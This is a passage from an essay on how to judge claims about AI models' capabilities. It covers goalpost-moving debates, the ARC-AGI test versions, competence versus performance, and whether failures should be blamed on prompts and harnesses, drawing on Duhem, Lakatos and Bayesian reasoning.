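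The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more…*, defends Marcus and Davis by arguing that scientists always need more sensitive instruments as they learn more about a phenomenon. This is a good defence of writing new tests, but it does not excuse anyone from recording the results of the old ones.

### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a harder case, because its designers have replaced the test twice as models caught up. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure it. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, gives the test's history up to the third version.

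| Version | Released | What it was meant to measure | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | About 5% at first, about 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Interpreting symbols, combining and applying rules | Close to human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning in interactive tasks | Below 1% in the first months |

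Scores on the third version were low at first but also rose. By September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

*Summits and Goalposts* argues that none of this is goalpost-moving, and that a fourth version would not be either. Chollet and his colleagues have a theory of what intelligence is, and they state what each version targets before models succeed at it. The essay contrasts them with critics who only add reasons why the latest success does not count, drawing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes.

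That is mostly convincing, but the designers also know what current models are bad at when they choose the next target. A score near zero at launch partly reflects that choice, and is weak evidence of how far models are from general intelligence. The designers could also use the argument to justify any number of new versions. It would be stronger if they named a result that would end the series, such as failing to find any more puzzles that people solve easily and models do not.

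Whether a new version moves the goalposts depends more on how people cite it. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forum post, supports its prediction partly with models' weaknesses on the first two versions, which it describes as a deliberately low bar. Models have since met much of that standard. If the post's author now cited the third version just as confidently, the author would be moving the goalposts, even though Chollet had not.

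Critics can also reply, as a commenter on the GPT-4 post did, that nobody has an exact account of what human flexibility consists of. As long as people keep finding important human abilities that a model lacks, critics can reasonably say "it's not AGI [artificial general intelligence] yet". A claim of generality covers nearly everything, so one serious gap refutes it, even if nobody named the gap in advance. But this argument only supports denying that AGI has arrived, and gives no reason to think that the next model will have the same gap.

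### Have defenders lowered the bar?

Critics make the opposite accusation about the word "AGI". In 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defined it as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans would not pass. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus compared Legg's definition to lowering a basketball rim from 10 feet to 7. "Whose goal post changed? Not mine," he wrote. Eighteen months earlier he had proposed defining AGI as "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which he says caused no controversy.

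His record partly supports him. The tests he proposed in 2022 for a bet with Elon Musk already included two that ordinary people could not pass. But he also argued that an AGI should never get long multiplication wrong, because nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person. People are bad at long multiplication, so he was demanding more than reliability "comparable to" a human's, and Legg's complaint is partly fair here.

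The dispute grew in February 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson's summary describes three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors say that current models meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third. They do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a body or independent goals. They think the critics demand more of machines than of people.

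In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse those who say AGI has arrived of weakening the term. AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they say that good benchmark scores do not show this. They accept that a general intelligence would presumably score well, so they too treat good scores as necessary but not sufficient.

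Some philosophers commenting on Daily Nous noticed a shift within the *Nature* article. Daniel Story pointed out that it begins by defining general intelligence by what humans can do, then rejects the demand for a body as biased towards humans. His criticism is fair if controlling a body counts as a cognitive task, which the definition leaves open. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they were the same.

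It is harder to show that Chen and his co-authors lowered an agreed standard, because there does not seem to have been one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. That ability comes in degrees, and the definition sets no threshold. The Turing test is not a new and easier standard either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also criticise people who redefine AGI in economic terms, but cite small productivity gains and firms' poor returns as evidence against AGI. Firms might fail to profit from a capable system for many reasons.

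### The rule of symmetry

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current systems depend on "human scaffolding" to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct errors. If that help explains part of a system's success, then bad help may explain part of another system's failure. The same reasoning applies to defenders' claims of success. If Lopopolo was right to blame his project's slow start on the environment rather than Codex, then the model shares credit for the code that followed with the tools his team built, so that code is not evidence about the model alone.

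Both cases follow from the rule that anyone who accepts the harness as an explanation of failures must also accept it as an explanation of successes, and vice versa.

Marcus's 2022 claim was about language models "on their own", and he made an exception for models combined with symbolic systems, so a model that gets its sums right by using a calculator does not refute it. But when he listed reasons for calling GPT-4 a failure, he included false statements by Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which ran GPT-4 inside a search harness. These statements were good evidence about chat-based search, the subject of that item, but much weaker evidence about GPT-4 on its own.

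The rule also applies to prompts. If the wording of the Trenton question caused the wrong answer, then Alexander's clearer wording was partly responsible for the right one. The person who tested GPT-4 on Marcus's examples first told it to complete each prompt in 50 words or less, an instruction the earlier models never received. The instruction probably made little difference, but anyone who thinks small changes of wording explain GPT-3's failures cannot assume that it did.

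The harness does not always deserve an equal share. Someone who has looked at what the software did can blame it for one failure and give it no credit for the next success, but under the rule they can't base that judgment on the outcome. If InterviewMate's bug had served a stored answer that happened to be right, the model would have deserved no more credit for it than it deserved blame for a wrong one.

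## What does it mean to say that the model itself can or cannot do something?

Blaming the harness for a failure assumes the model had an ability that the harness kept it from showing. A critic can reply that a model is no more than what it does, so there is no hidden ability behind a wrong answer. Linguists had a version of this argument about people long before language models existed.

### Competence and performance

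In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, an idealised knowledge of the grammar of their language, from their performance, how they use the language in practice. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) lists memory limits, distractions and slips of the tongue among the things that can make performance worse than competence. For example, someone who knows English can still lose track of a long sentence.

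The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of humans and machines need the same distinction. According to the summary of his argument in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, scores may not reflect competence when researchers give people and machines a task in different ways. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe an example in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human study had used.

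The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) quotes him as writing that when these models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". More time can help people recover from misreading a sentence, but he thinks it doesn't help a model. Hu and Levy take his reason to be that the same weights and the same text always give the same probabilities for the next word. That is true of a single step but less true of a whole answer, because a model that writes out intermediate steps gets more computation and often does better.

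Millière accepts that poor test conditions can make a model look worse than it is, but does not think this is quite what Chomsky meant. He sees a closer parallel to Chomsky's idea in a network where several internal mechanisms compete to control the output.

Chomsky's definition also raises the question of whether a network knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this question by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. But then whether a model counts as competent depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal, and a defender could say that conditions were not ideal whenever the model fails.

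### Capability as success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin give a more exact account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They adapt an old philosophical analysis of human ability, on which being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried.

They identify the model with the trained function that takes in a list of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Everything else is a background condition, including the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), the rule for picking a token from the scores, the prompt, and any filters or tools. They think most AI researchers implicitly hold that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. This deals with Firestone's worry, since a failure in one set-up does not matter if the model succeeds in another. But this standard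 is too generous. If a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

They therefore add a condition. A model can do X if there is a set of background conditions *B* for which the following holds reliably across questions that test X:

if the model's output under *B* is an attempt at X, then the output succeeds at X.

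Harding and Sharadin count a model's output as an attempt at X if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at X. They do not claim that a model tries in the way a person does. To test whether an output is an attempt, they change the input and check whether the output changes when, and only when, the change matters to X. For an addition question, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The "output 57" prompt fails this test because the answer stays at 57 whatever the numbers are.

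Li and colleagues' experiments on the car-wash question fit this pattern well. They paired questions whose answers should differ, and they also varied the distance, which should not affect the answer.

On this account, researchers would evaluate a model by writing many questions and running them under several sets of background conditions. They would discard the outputs that are not attempts, using a test fixed in advance, and check whether the rest are reliably right under at least one set of conditions. A high benchmark score does not establish a capability if the model has memorised the answers, as GPT-4 largely had for one set of cause-and-effect questions that Harding and Sharadin mention. Giving two models the same prompt is not necessarily a fair comparison, since the prompt may suit one and hamper the other. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under the conditions where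 it does best, whereas HELM, a large 2022 comparison, used the same prompting for every model. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it attempts them, not how well it does when it tries.

Discarding outputs is the weakest part of the procedure. Suppose a model is bad at multiplying long numbers and gives a different wrong product each time someone rewords the question. Read strictly, the test does not count these outputs as attempts at multiplication, because rewording changed them. The researchers would then discard the failures that a critic would cite. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this. They say the evidence is better the more questions the model attempts, and they describe their test as only one possible way to recognise an attempt. Anyone who uses the test should at least report how many outputs they discarded.

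A model that never attempts X poses a similar difficulty, since "if it attempts X, it succeeds" is then trivially true. Harding and Sharadin discuss this for an imaginary model that no prompt can induce to produce hate speech. They suggest fixing this by requiring that the model could realistically do something that would lead to X.

### What can hide a competence

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a model fail at something it is competent to do: task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the network.

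Task demands are difficulties in a test that are not part of what it is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured the effect of one such demand using pairs of sentences like "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one condition, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, and it had to answer 1 or 2. In the other, they asked nothing and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Guessing would score 50% either way, so neither method benefited more from luck.

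They tested 13 models with public weights, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Reading the probabilities generally gave higher scores than asking, and the gap was generally larger for smaller models. The Pythia and OLMo models did hardly better than chance when asked. The weights and sentences were the same in both conditions, so the lower scores understated what the networks had learned about grammar.

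The result is somewhat dated, and today's assistants may show a much smaller gap. All 13 models were base models, which had learned to continue text but had no further training in answering questions, so their poor answers are not surprising. Hu and Frank also tried only one wording of the question, and the link between model size and the gap in grammar scores was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). But the results support Hu and Levy's earlier conclusion, from a similar experiment on six models, that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the rule. Outsiders often cannot make the better measurement because they cannot look up the probabilities it requires. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its models.

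An easier test can also give too much credit. Hu and Frank used trick problems such as one where a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3 and the right one is $1.50. A model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they gave other, odd answers a much higher probability than either. Calling this a hidden ability to solve the problem would be a mistake.

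It can also be unclear whether a demand is separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop, though they admit that people have to keep track of positions too. One could check by asking the models to find the letter two places further on in a shuffled alphabet, with no analogy involved. If the models can do that, counting is not the explanation. If they can't, a critic may still say that coping with an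 unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy, which no experiment will settle.

Step-by-step prompting is the usual example of giving a model more computation, but it also makes the model put its reasoning into words. Geiping and colleagues' experimental model, Huginn-0125, can instead do extra rounds of internal processing without writing anything. Millière and Rathkopf show its results on a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and needs larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". The weights and the sentence stayed the same, so the first answer did not show that the model was unable to find the right one.

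Interference occurs when a network has a mechanism that would give the right answer, but another mechanism gets in the way. Nanda and colleagues found this in a small network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network developed a general method for these sums while answers it had memorised earlier were still lowering its score on new ones. Later in training, the memorised answers disappeared. So for a time the network had the method but still failed, and nobody could have known this from its scores alone.

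In the car-wash failures, a habit of recommending walking for short distances may likewise override the knowledge that the car has to be there. But finding the habit does not show that there is a working mechanism for it to override, and Millière and Rathkopf's examples of interference come from networks trained only on clock sums.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Language models are known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that this is weak evidence about their ability to think. A tokenizer may cut the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network receives three units rather than the ten letters themselves. They consider this more like a limit of perception than of cognition. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* contains a similar example about people, that a blocked view does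 not show that someone cannot read.

The comparison is imperfect, because someone can remove what blocks a person's view, whereas a network that learned from tokens has no other way to take in text. Harding and Sharadin count the tokenizer as a background condition, partly because other researchers have improved a model's scores on abstract puzzles by cutting up the input differently. But they also propose that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation should count as part of the model. Almost everyone who asks about "strawberry" uses the tokenizer that the model came with, so by that principle the tokenizer could reasonably count as either a background condition or part of the model. Harding and Sharadin say the choice is largely a convention, which seems right.

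The cause of the wrong count is a matter of fact rather than convention, but Grzankowski and colleagues report no experiment on it. The network may have poor access to the letters, or it may be bad at counting, as Webb and colleagues say of models without tools. Someone could test this by typing the word with spaces between the letters, so that each letter is likely to become its own token. If the model then counts correctly, access to the letters was probably the problem. Another test is to ask how many times a whole word appears in a list. If the model also gets that wrong, poor access to letters isn't the only reason it miscounts.

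A third possibility is that the network learned from its training text how each token is spelled. If it can spell "strawberry" on request but miscounts the letters when it answers directly, it had the information and did not use it, so the fault is not in the input. These checks should use other words too, because "strawberry" is now so well known that a model may have memorised the answer.

Miscounting the letters in one word is weak evidence that a model cannot count. If the model also miscounts the letters in many other words, that is good evidence that it cannot reliably answer questions about the letters in ordinary text. Blaming the tokenizer does not rebut this second claim, because the model always receives ordinary text through the tokenizer.

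### Eliciting an answer or supplying it

Spacing out the letters has a drawback as a test, because the person who does it has already spelled the word for the model. Anyone who defends a model by finding a better prompt faces the same problem. If any successful prompt proved a capability, a prompt that contained the solution would prove it too, and every model would count as able to do any task whose solution someone could write in the prompt.

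Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts detects simple copying only if the researcher chooses the changes to the input carefully. They define a prompting strategy as any procedure that turns a question into an input, so a program that works out each sum and writes the result into the prompt would count. The model's output would then change with the numbers and stay the same after rewording, as the test requires, even though the program had done all the adding. The researcher would have to put a wrong result in the prompt and see whether the model repeats it. Harding and Sharadin say that the changes should distinguish the task from whatever else the model might be doing, so their account can handle this case. It is less clear what their account implies about help that the model must still apply, such as advice on method.

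Choosing among prompts can supply an answer even if none of them contains any information. Suppose a model guesses on ten yes-or-no questions. Its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. But if someone tries 1,000 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt scores ten out of ten is

1 − (1 − 1/1024)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.62

A person who picks the best prompt by its score has used the answer key, and so has supplied the answers. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the model's score on another.

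At least three criteria could plausibly separate eliciting an answer from supplying it. Help might count as supplying the answer if it carries information specific to the task, if it does not transfer to new cases, or if the model could not have produced it. The table applies these criteria to a model that has to add two numbers.

| Help | Specific to the task? | Transfers to new sums? | Could the model have produced it? |
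|---|---|---|---|
| A general hint, such as "check your work" | No | Yes, if it helps at all | Almost certainly |
| A worked example of a different sum | Partly | Yes, if the model can follow it | Ask it to write one |
| A calculator | It holds nothing about this sum in advance | Yes | Perhaps, as a program |

The general hint counts as eliciting under all three lines. But a hint can be worded generally and still remove much of the difficulty. "List the necessary conditions first" fits any question, but most of the difficulty in the car-wash question is noticing that there is a condition.

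The worked example is harder to classify. For ordinary addition, it may mainly show the model what to do, and Harding and Sharadin describe examples in prompts as partly a way to get a model to attempt the right task. But suppose the example is of an invented operation, 3 ★ 4 = 11, with the explanation that the rule adds the first number to twice the second. A model that then answers 17 for 5 ★ 6 has a real capability to learn a rule from an example, but it did not know the rule beforehand. Success on new cases therefore does not show whether the model already knew the method or learned it from the prompt. It would be more informative to replace the worked example with one that shows only the format of the answer. If the score stays up, the model probably needed the worked example only to identify the task, and if it falls, the model probably learned the method from it.

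Two of the three lines fail for a calculator, which holds no information about the particular sum and works on every new one, but plainly does not reveal a hidden ability to add. Asking what the model could have produced works better. A model that passes 23 and 34 to a calculator has only recognised an addition problem and copied the numbers, whereas a model that writes a correct program for addition has supplied the method itself, and the software that runs the program only carries it out. But "could have produced it" is another claim about capability, which someone has to test with more prompts. If the model writes a hundred hints and a person who knows the answer picks the one that works, some of the credit belongs to that person.

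So none of these lines works in every case. It is more useful to ask which part of the task was left to the model, because a success is evidence only about that part. How much help the original claim allowed remains in dispute, and people rarely specify it. Lampinen's examples were fair in a comparison with people who had received training, but would not have been fair in defending the claim that models can handle deeply nested sentences without any preparation.

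### Do only systems have capabilities?

One response to these difficulties is that only whole systems have capabilities. A network by itself turns tokens into scores. Other software has to split the text into tokens, choose output tokens from the scores and carry out any actions, so every observed success was the success of a system.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give this view some support. They point out that an ability missing from a model on its own may appear once someone adds a harness. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, adding explicit steps for reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. They compare the records that a harness stores to the notebook in a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. If someone reliably consults a notebook, it can do the job of memory,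 and Clark and Chalmers conclude that it should count as part of the person's thinking. van Duijn and colleagues do not conclude that models have no capabilities of their own. They say that different studies are about different units, and that readers have to keep track of which.

The view works well for claims about products. It also resolves the calculator puzzle, since the system can add and there is nothing further to decide. Harding and Sharadin partly agree with it, because they think very complex scaffolding is best treated as creating a new model.

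The main objection is that developers put one model into many harnesses and run many models in one harness. Someone deciding whether to replace the model or rewrite the harness has to know what each contributes, and they cannot learn that from a fact about the pair. Looking inside the system does not yet help much either. Van Duijn and colleagues found almost no studies of the internal workings of models acting within a harness, so nearly all the evidence about such systems comes from their behaviour.

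Harding and Sharadin's example of a content filter makes the same point about safety. If a filter blocks every harmful output from a model, the system cannot produce harmful text, but on their account the model still can. Someone who thinks that only systems have capabilities can reply that the unfiltered model is a different system, which had the capability all along. But it may be that nobody has run that system yet, in which case the reason to expect it to be dangerous is what people already know about the model.

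## When does reassigning a failure make a claim about capability untestable?

When a model fails a task, its defender may say that it would have succeeded with another prompt or harness. That claim may be reasonable while nobody has tried the alternative. But if someone tries one and the model fails again, the defender can say the same thing about the next alternative. Each reply may sound plausible, but if the defender can always give another, no result can show that the claim is wrong.

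### What successes and failures can prove

The defender's claim has this form:

There is a prompt *p* and a harness *h* such that the model succeeds with *p* in *h*.

Logicians call this an existential claim. One success proves it, but a failure rules out only the combination of prompt and harness that someone tried, so no finite run of failures refutes it. A critic who says that nothing will work is making a universal claim:

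For every prompt *p* and every harness *h*, the model fails with *p* in *h*.

One success refutes the claim that a model lacks a capability, but no finite number of failures proves it. Gwern Branwen made the same point about GPT-3 in 2020 when he wrote that sampling could prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

Nobody could try every possible prompt, although the number is finite because a model can take in only so many tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts of just ten tokens, and there is no limit on the number of programs that could serve as a harness.

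The defender's claim may still be true, and finding the right prompt would show that. But the claim is a poor answer to a failure, because the defender could make it even if the model were incapable.

Both claims become testable once someone names a class of prompts, a budget and a success rate. For the car-wash kind of question, a defender might say:

Someone who tries at most 20 prompts on practice questions, each prompt under 100 words and none mentioning the hidden requirement, will find one that gets this model to answer at least 80% of new questions correctly in this harness.

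The critic says they will not. To find out, someone runs the search, picks the prompt that did best on the practice questions, and tries it on 20 new ones. A model with a true success rate of 80% would get ten or fewer right only about once in 400 such tests, so a score of ten would be strong evidence against the defender. A model with a true rate of 50% would get 19 or more right only about once in 50,000 tests, so a score of 19 would show that the success rate with this prompt is well above 50%. A score of 15 would not settle the dispute, and they would need more questions.

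The restriction on prompts keeps the defender from supplying the answer. The budget limits the search, and the success rate keeps one lucky or unlucky attempt from deciding the result. A defender who loses can still believe that 200 prompts would have been enough, but that is a new claim, and an honest defender would admit that the old one was wrong.

### Which assumption failed?

Even the limited claim takes some things for granted, such as that the grader marks the answers correctly. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made a general point of this in the early 1900s. As Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, quotes him, "the physicist can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test". A hypothesis usually predicts something only in combination with auxiliary assumptions. If *C* is the claim, *A* the auxiliary assumptions and *O* the predicted observation,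 a failed test has this form:

If *C* and *A*, then *O*. But not *O*. Therefore, not both *C* and *A*.

Suppose someone claims that a model can take account of a hidden requirement. To predict from this that the model will answer "drive" to the car-wash question, they must also assume that the question is clear, that the harness passes it on intact, and that the grader reads the reply correctly. If the model answers "walk", the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but logic doesn't determine which. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem "holist underdetermination".

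The American philosopher W. V. Quine took the idea further in 1951. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people change enough of their other beliefs, and that experience tests the whole of science at once. Gillies thinks this goes too far. The astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus in the 1840s relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar, so only a limited group of assumptions was under test.

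A failure in a typical AI test also has few possible causes: the model, the prompt, the rest of the context, the harness, the task environment, the grader and chance. People can inspect or replace most of these within a day, which is much easier than checking for an unknown planet. Duhem's point therefore explains why a single failure does not settle who is right, but it does not excuse a defender from examining the other possible causes.

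Gillies also notes that some hypotheses can be tested almost alone. Under Kepler's first law, planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and a large number of observed positions that did not fit such an ellipse would refute the law. A claim about AI capability leaves fewer excuses for failure when it specifies more of the set-up. The claim "this model, with this prompt in this harness, gets at least 80% of these questions right" is much like Kepler's law in this respect. Someone who makes it cannot blame the prompt or the harness for a low score, because the claim includes both.

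Duhem thought there were limits to what scientists could reasonably blame for a failed prediction. In the 19th century, the particle theory of light predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault's experiment showed that it travels more slowly. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory for years by adding and changing auxiliary assumptions, then gave it up. Logic did not compel him to, but Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of "good sense". Gillies agrees, but calls this a starting point for further analysis rather than a solution. Duhem's own record shows the risk of relying on good sense, since he rejected atomism and Einstein's theory of relativity. Two people who disagree about a chatbot will each think that they are the one showing good sense, so they need a more explicit standard.

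### Neptune and Vulcan

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would falsify it. He objected to people who save a refuted theory by "introducing ad hoc some auxiliary assumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). Here, an ad hoc change means one that explains away a failure without predicting anything new. The claim "some prompt will work" fails Popper's standard because no observation would falsify it, but the version that specifies a budget and a success rate meets it.

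Imre Lakatos thought Popper's rule would condemn much good science, because scientists often keep a theory after a failed prediction and are often right to. He therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a "hard core" of central claims, which scientists protect by changing auxiliary assumptions. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its rivals nor common knowledge would suggest, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

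The usual example of a good change is the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers in the 1840s found that Uranus did not follow the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were no planets beyond Uranus. They worked out the mass and position another planet would need. In September 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position.

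Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts about 41 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. He proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, lay between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades but never confirmed that it existed. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity, which predicted an extra shift of about 43 seconds without another planet. Gillies points out that the two anomalies looked very similar, but the fault lay in an auxiliary assumption for Uranus and in the main theory for Mercury.

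Le Verrier was not moving the goalposts in either case. He could not have known in advance which part was wrong, and both times he told other astronomers where to look. Responding to each failed search by saying that Vulcan was too dark to see or happened to be behind the Sun would have been moving the goalposts, unless those claims had consequences that someone could check.

Vulcan also complicates the rule that one success proves an existential claim. In 1859 a French amateur reported seeing an object cross the Sun, and Le Verrier announced that Vulcan had been discovered. A sound sighting would have proved that the planet existed, but this one was mistaken. A model's single success can also mislead, because the grader may have made a mistake, the model may have guessed, or the prompt may have given the answer away. Duhem's problem applies to successes as well as failures, though most of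 these doubts soon disappear if other people can repeat the success.

The same standard applies to the coding agent that kept rewriting functions its project already had. The claim that the agent "needs better context" explains the failure but makes no specific prediction. A more testable claim is that the file with those functions is missing from its context. If so, the agent should stop duplicating them once someone adds the file. It should also do better on parts of the project whose files it can already see, which nobody may have checked. If it keeps duplicating functions with the file in its context, the explanation has failed, as Vulcan did, and the model becomes a more likely cause.

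Lakatos required a prediction to be surprising, and finding a prompt that works after trying hundreds is not very surprising. Most people would expect at least one to work occasionally, even if the model were mostly guessing, so finding one does little to support the claim that the earlier prompts were at fault. The defender would have stronger evidence if they named one change in advance and it worked at once on questions that nobody had tried.

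Lakatos's standard sets no deadline, which makes it weak for settling disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Lakatos treated being scientific as a matter of degree and thought that degenerating programmes could recover. A defender whose last five explanations have failed can therefore say that the sixth will start the recovery. A critic using the standard can reply that the programme is degenerating, but not that it is over.

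### How much ten failures should count

Probability gives a more exact answer to how much a failure should count when the harness may be to blame. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a model is capable of a task. If it is capable, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.2, and if it is not, every attempt fails. The model then fails ten times, and the attempts are independent. A capable model would do this with a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.107. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is capable falls to

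(0.5 × 0.107) / (0.5 × 0.107 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.10

Now suppose there is also a 0.5 chance that the harness has a fault that blocks every attempt, whether or not the model is capable. A capable model would then fail ten times with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107, or about 0.554, and the result becomes

(0.5 × 0.554) / (0.5 × 0.554 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.36

Repeating the test in the same harness hardly helps. A capable model has at least a 0.5 chance of failing every attempt, no matter how many there are, because the harness may be blocking it, so the probability that the model is capable never falls below 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. Testing the model in other harnesses helps much more, as long as a fault in one harness doesn't make a fault in another more likely.

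| Test | Failures | Probability that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|
| One harness that certainly works | 10 | 0.10 |
| One harness that may block every attempt | 10 | 0.36 |
| The same harness, with more attempts | 30 | 0.33 |
| Three such harnesses, ten attempts each | 30 | 0.15 |
| Thirty such harnesses, one attempt each | 30 | 0.04 |

The last three rows all involve 30 failures, but these are much stronger evidence when they come from different harnesses. Testers should therefore vary the part they suspect instead of repeating the same test. If they suspect the prompt, they should change it, because they would learn almost nothing about whether it was at fault from a hundred more runs with the old one.

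Using thirty independent harnesses is unrealistic because building them takes work and harnesses often share components. If the three harnesses in the table all used the same faulty tool for reading files, they would count as one, and 30 failures would leave the probability at about one third. Checking the harness directly may take less work. If a check showed that it was working, the probability after ten failures would fall from 0.36 to 0.10 without another attempt by the model.

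How much a harness explanation protects a claim of capability depends on how likely a blocked harness was before the test. If that chance was 0.5, failures cannot push the probability that the model is capable below one third. If it was 0.1, the lower limit is about 0.09, and if it was 0.01, the limit is about 0.01. A defender who was confident in the harness before the test but calls it the obvious cause afterwards is claiming more protection than their earlier view allows. The failures do give them some reason to suspect the harness, but the calculation already accounts for that.

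The same arithmetic shows the problem with the unlimited claim that some harness will work. Suppose "capable" means only that the model would succeed in one harness out of a thousand, chosen at random. Ten failures in each of a hundred harnesses would lower the probability that the model is capable from 0.5 to only about 0.48. The failures are weak evidence against the claim because it barely predicts success, which also makes it of little use to anyone who wants to know whether the model will work for them.

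A defender can use these numbers to make a prediction. Someone who is certain that the model is capable should conclude from ten failures that the harness is probably blocking it, with a probability of about 90%. They should also expect about an 89% chance that the model would succeed at least once in ten attempts in a working harness. If they predict this and the model does succeed, they have good evidence that the old harness was blocking it. If they won't predict success even in a harness they have checked themselves, it is hard to see what they mean by calling the model capable.

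All these figures depend on invented starting values. Real attempts are also rarely independent, because a model that misreads a question once will often misread it again. Ten similar failures may therefore provide little more information than two or three, which is another reason to vary the test rather than repeat it.

### Is the idea of AGI degenerating?

In *The AGI Mirage* (2026), independent researcher James Longmire applies Lakatos's test to the whole pursuit of artificial general intelligence and argues that disagreement about what "AGI" means is a symptom of a degenerating research programme. LessWrong automatically rejected the essay and another version, *AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic*, under its rule against posts that rely heavily on language models. Longmire had disclosed that he used AI for drafting. The rejection has no bearing on whether his argument is right, and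 the essay is worth examining closely because he was unusually explicit about what would change his mind.

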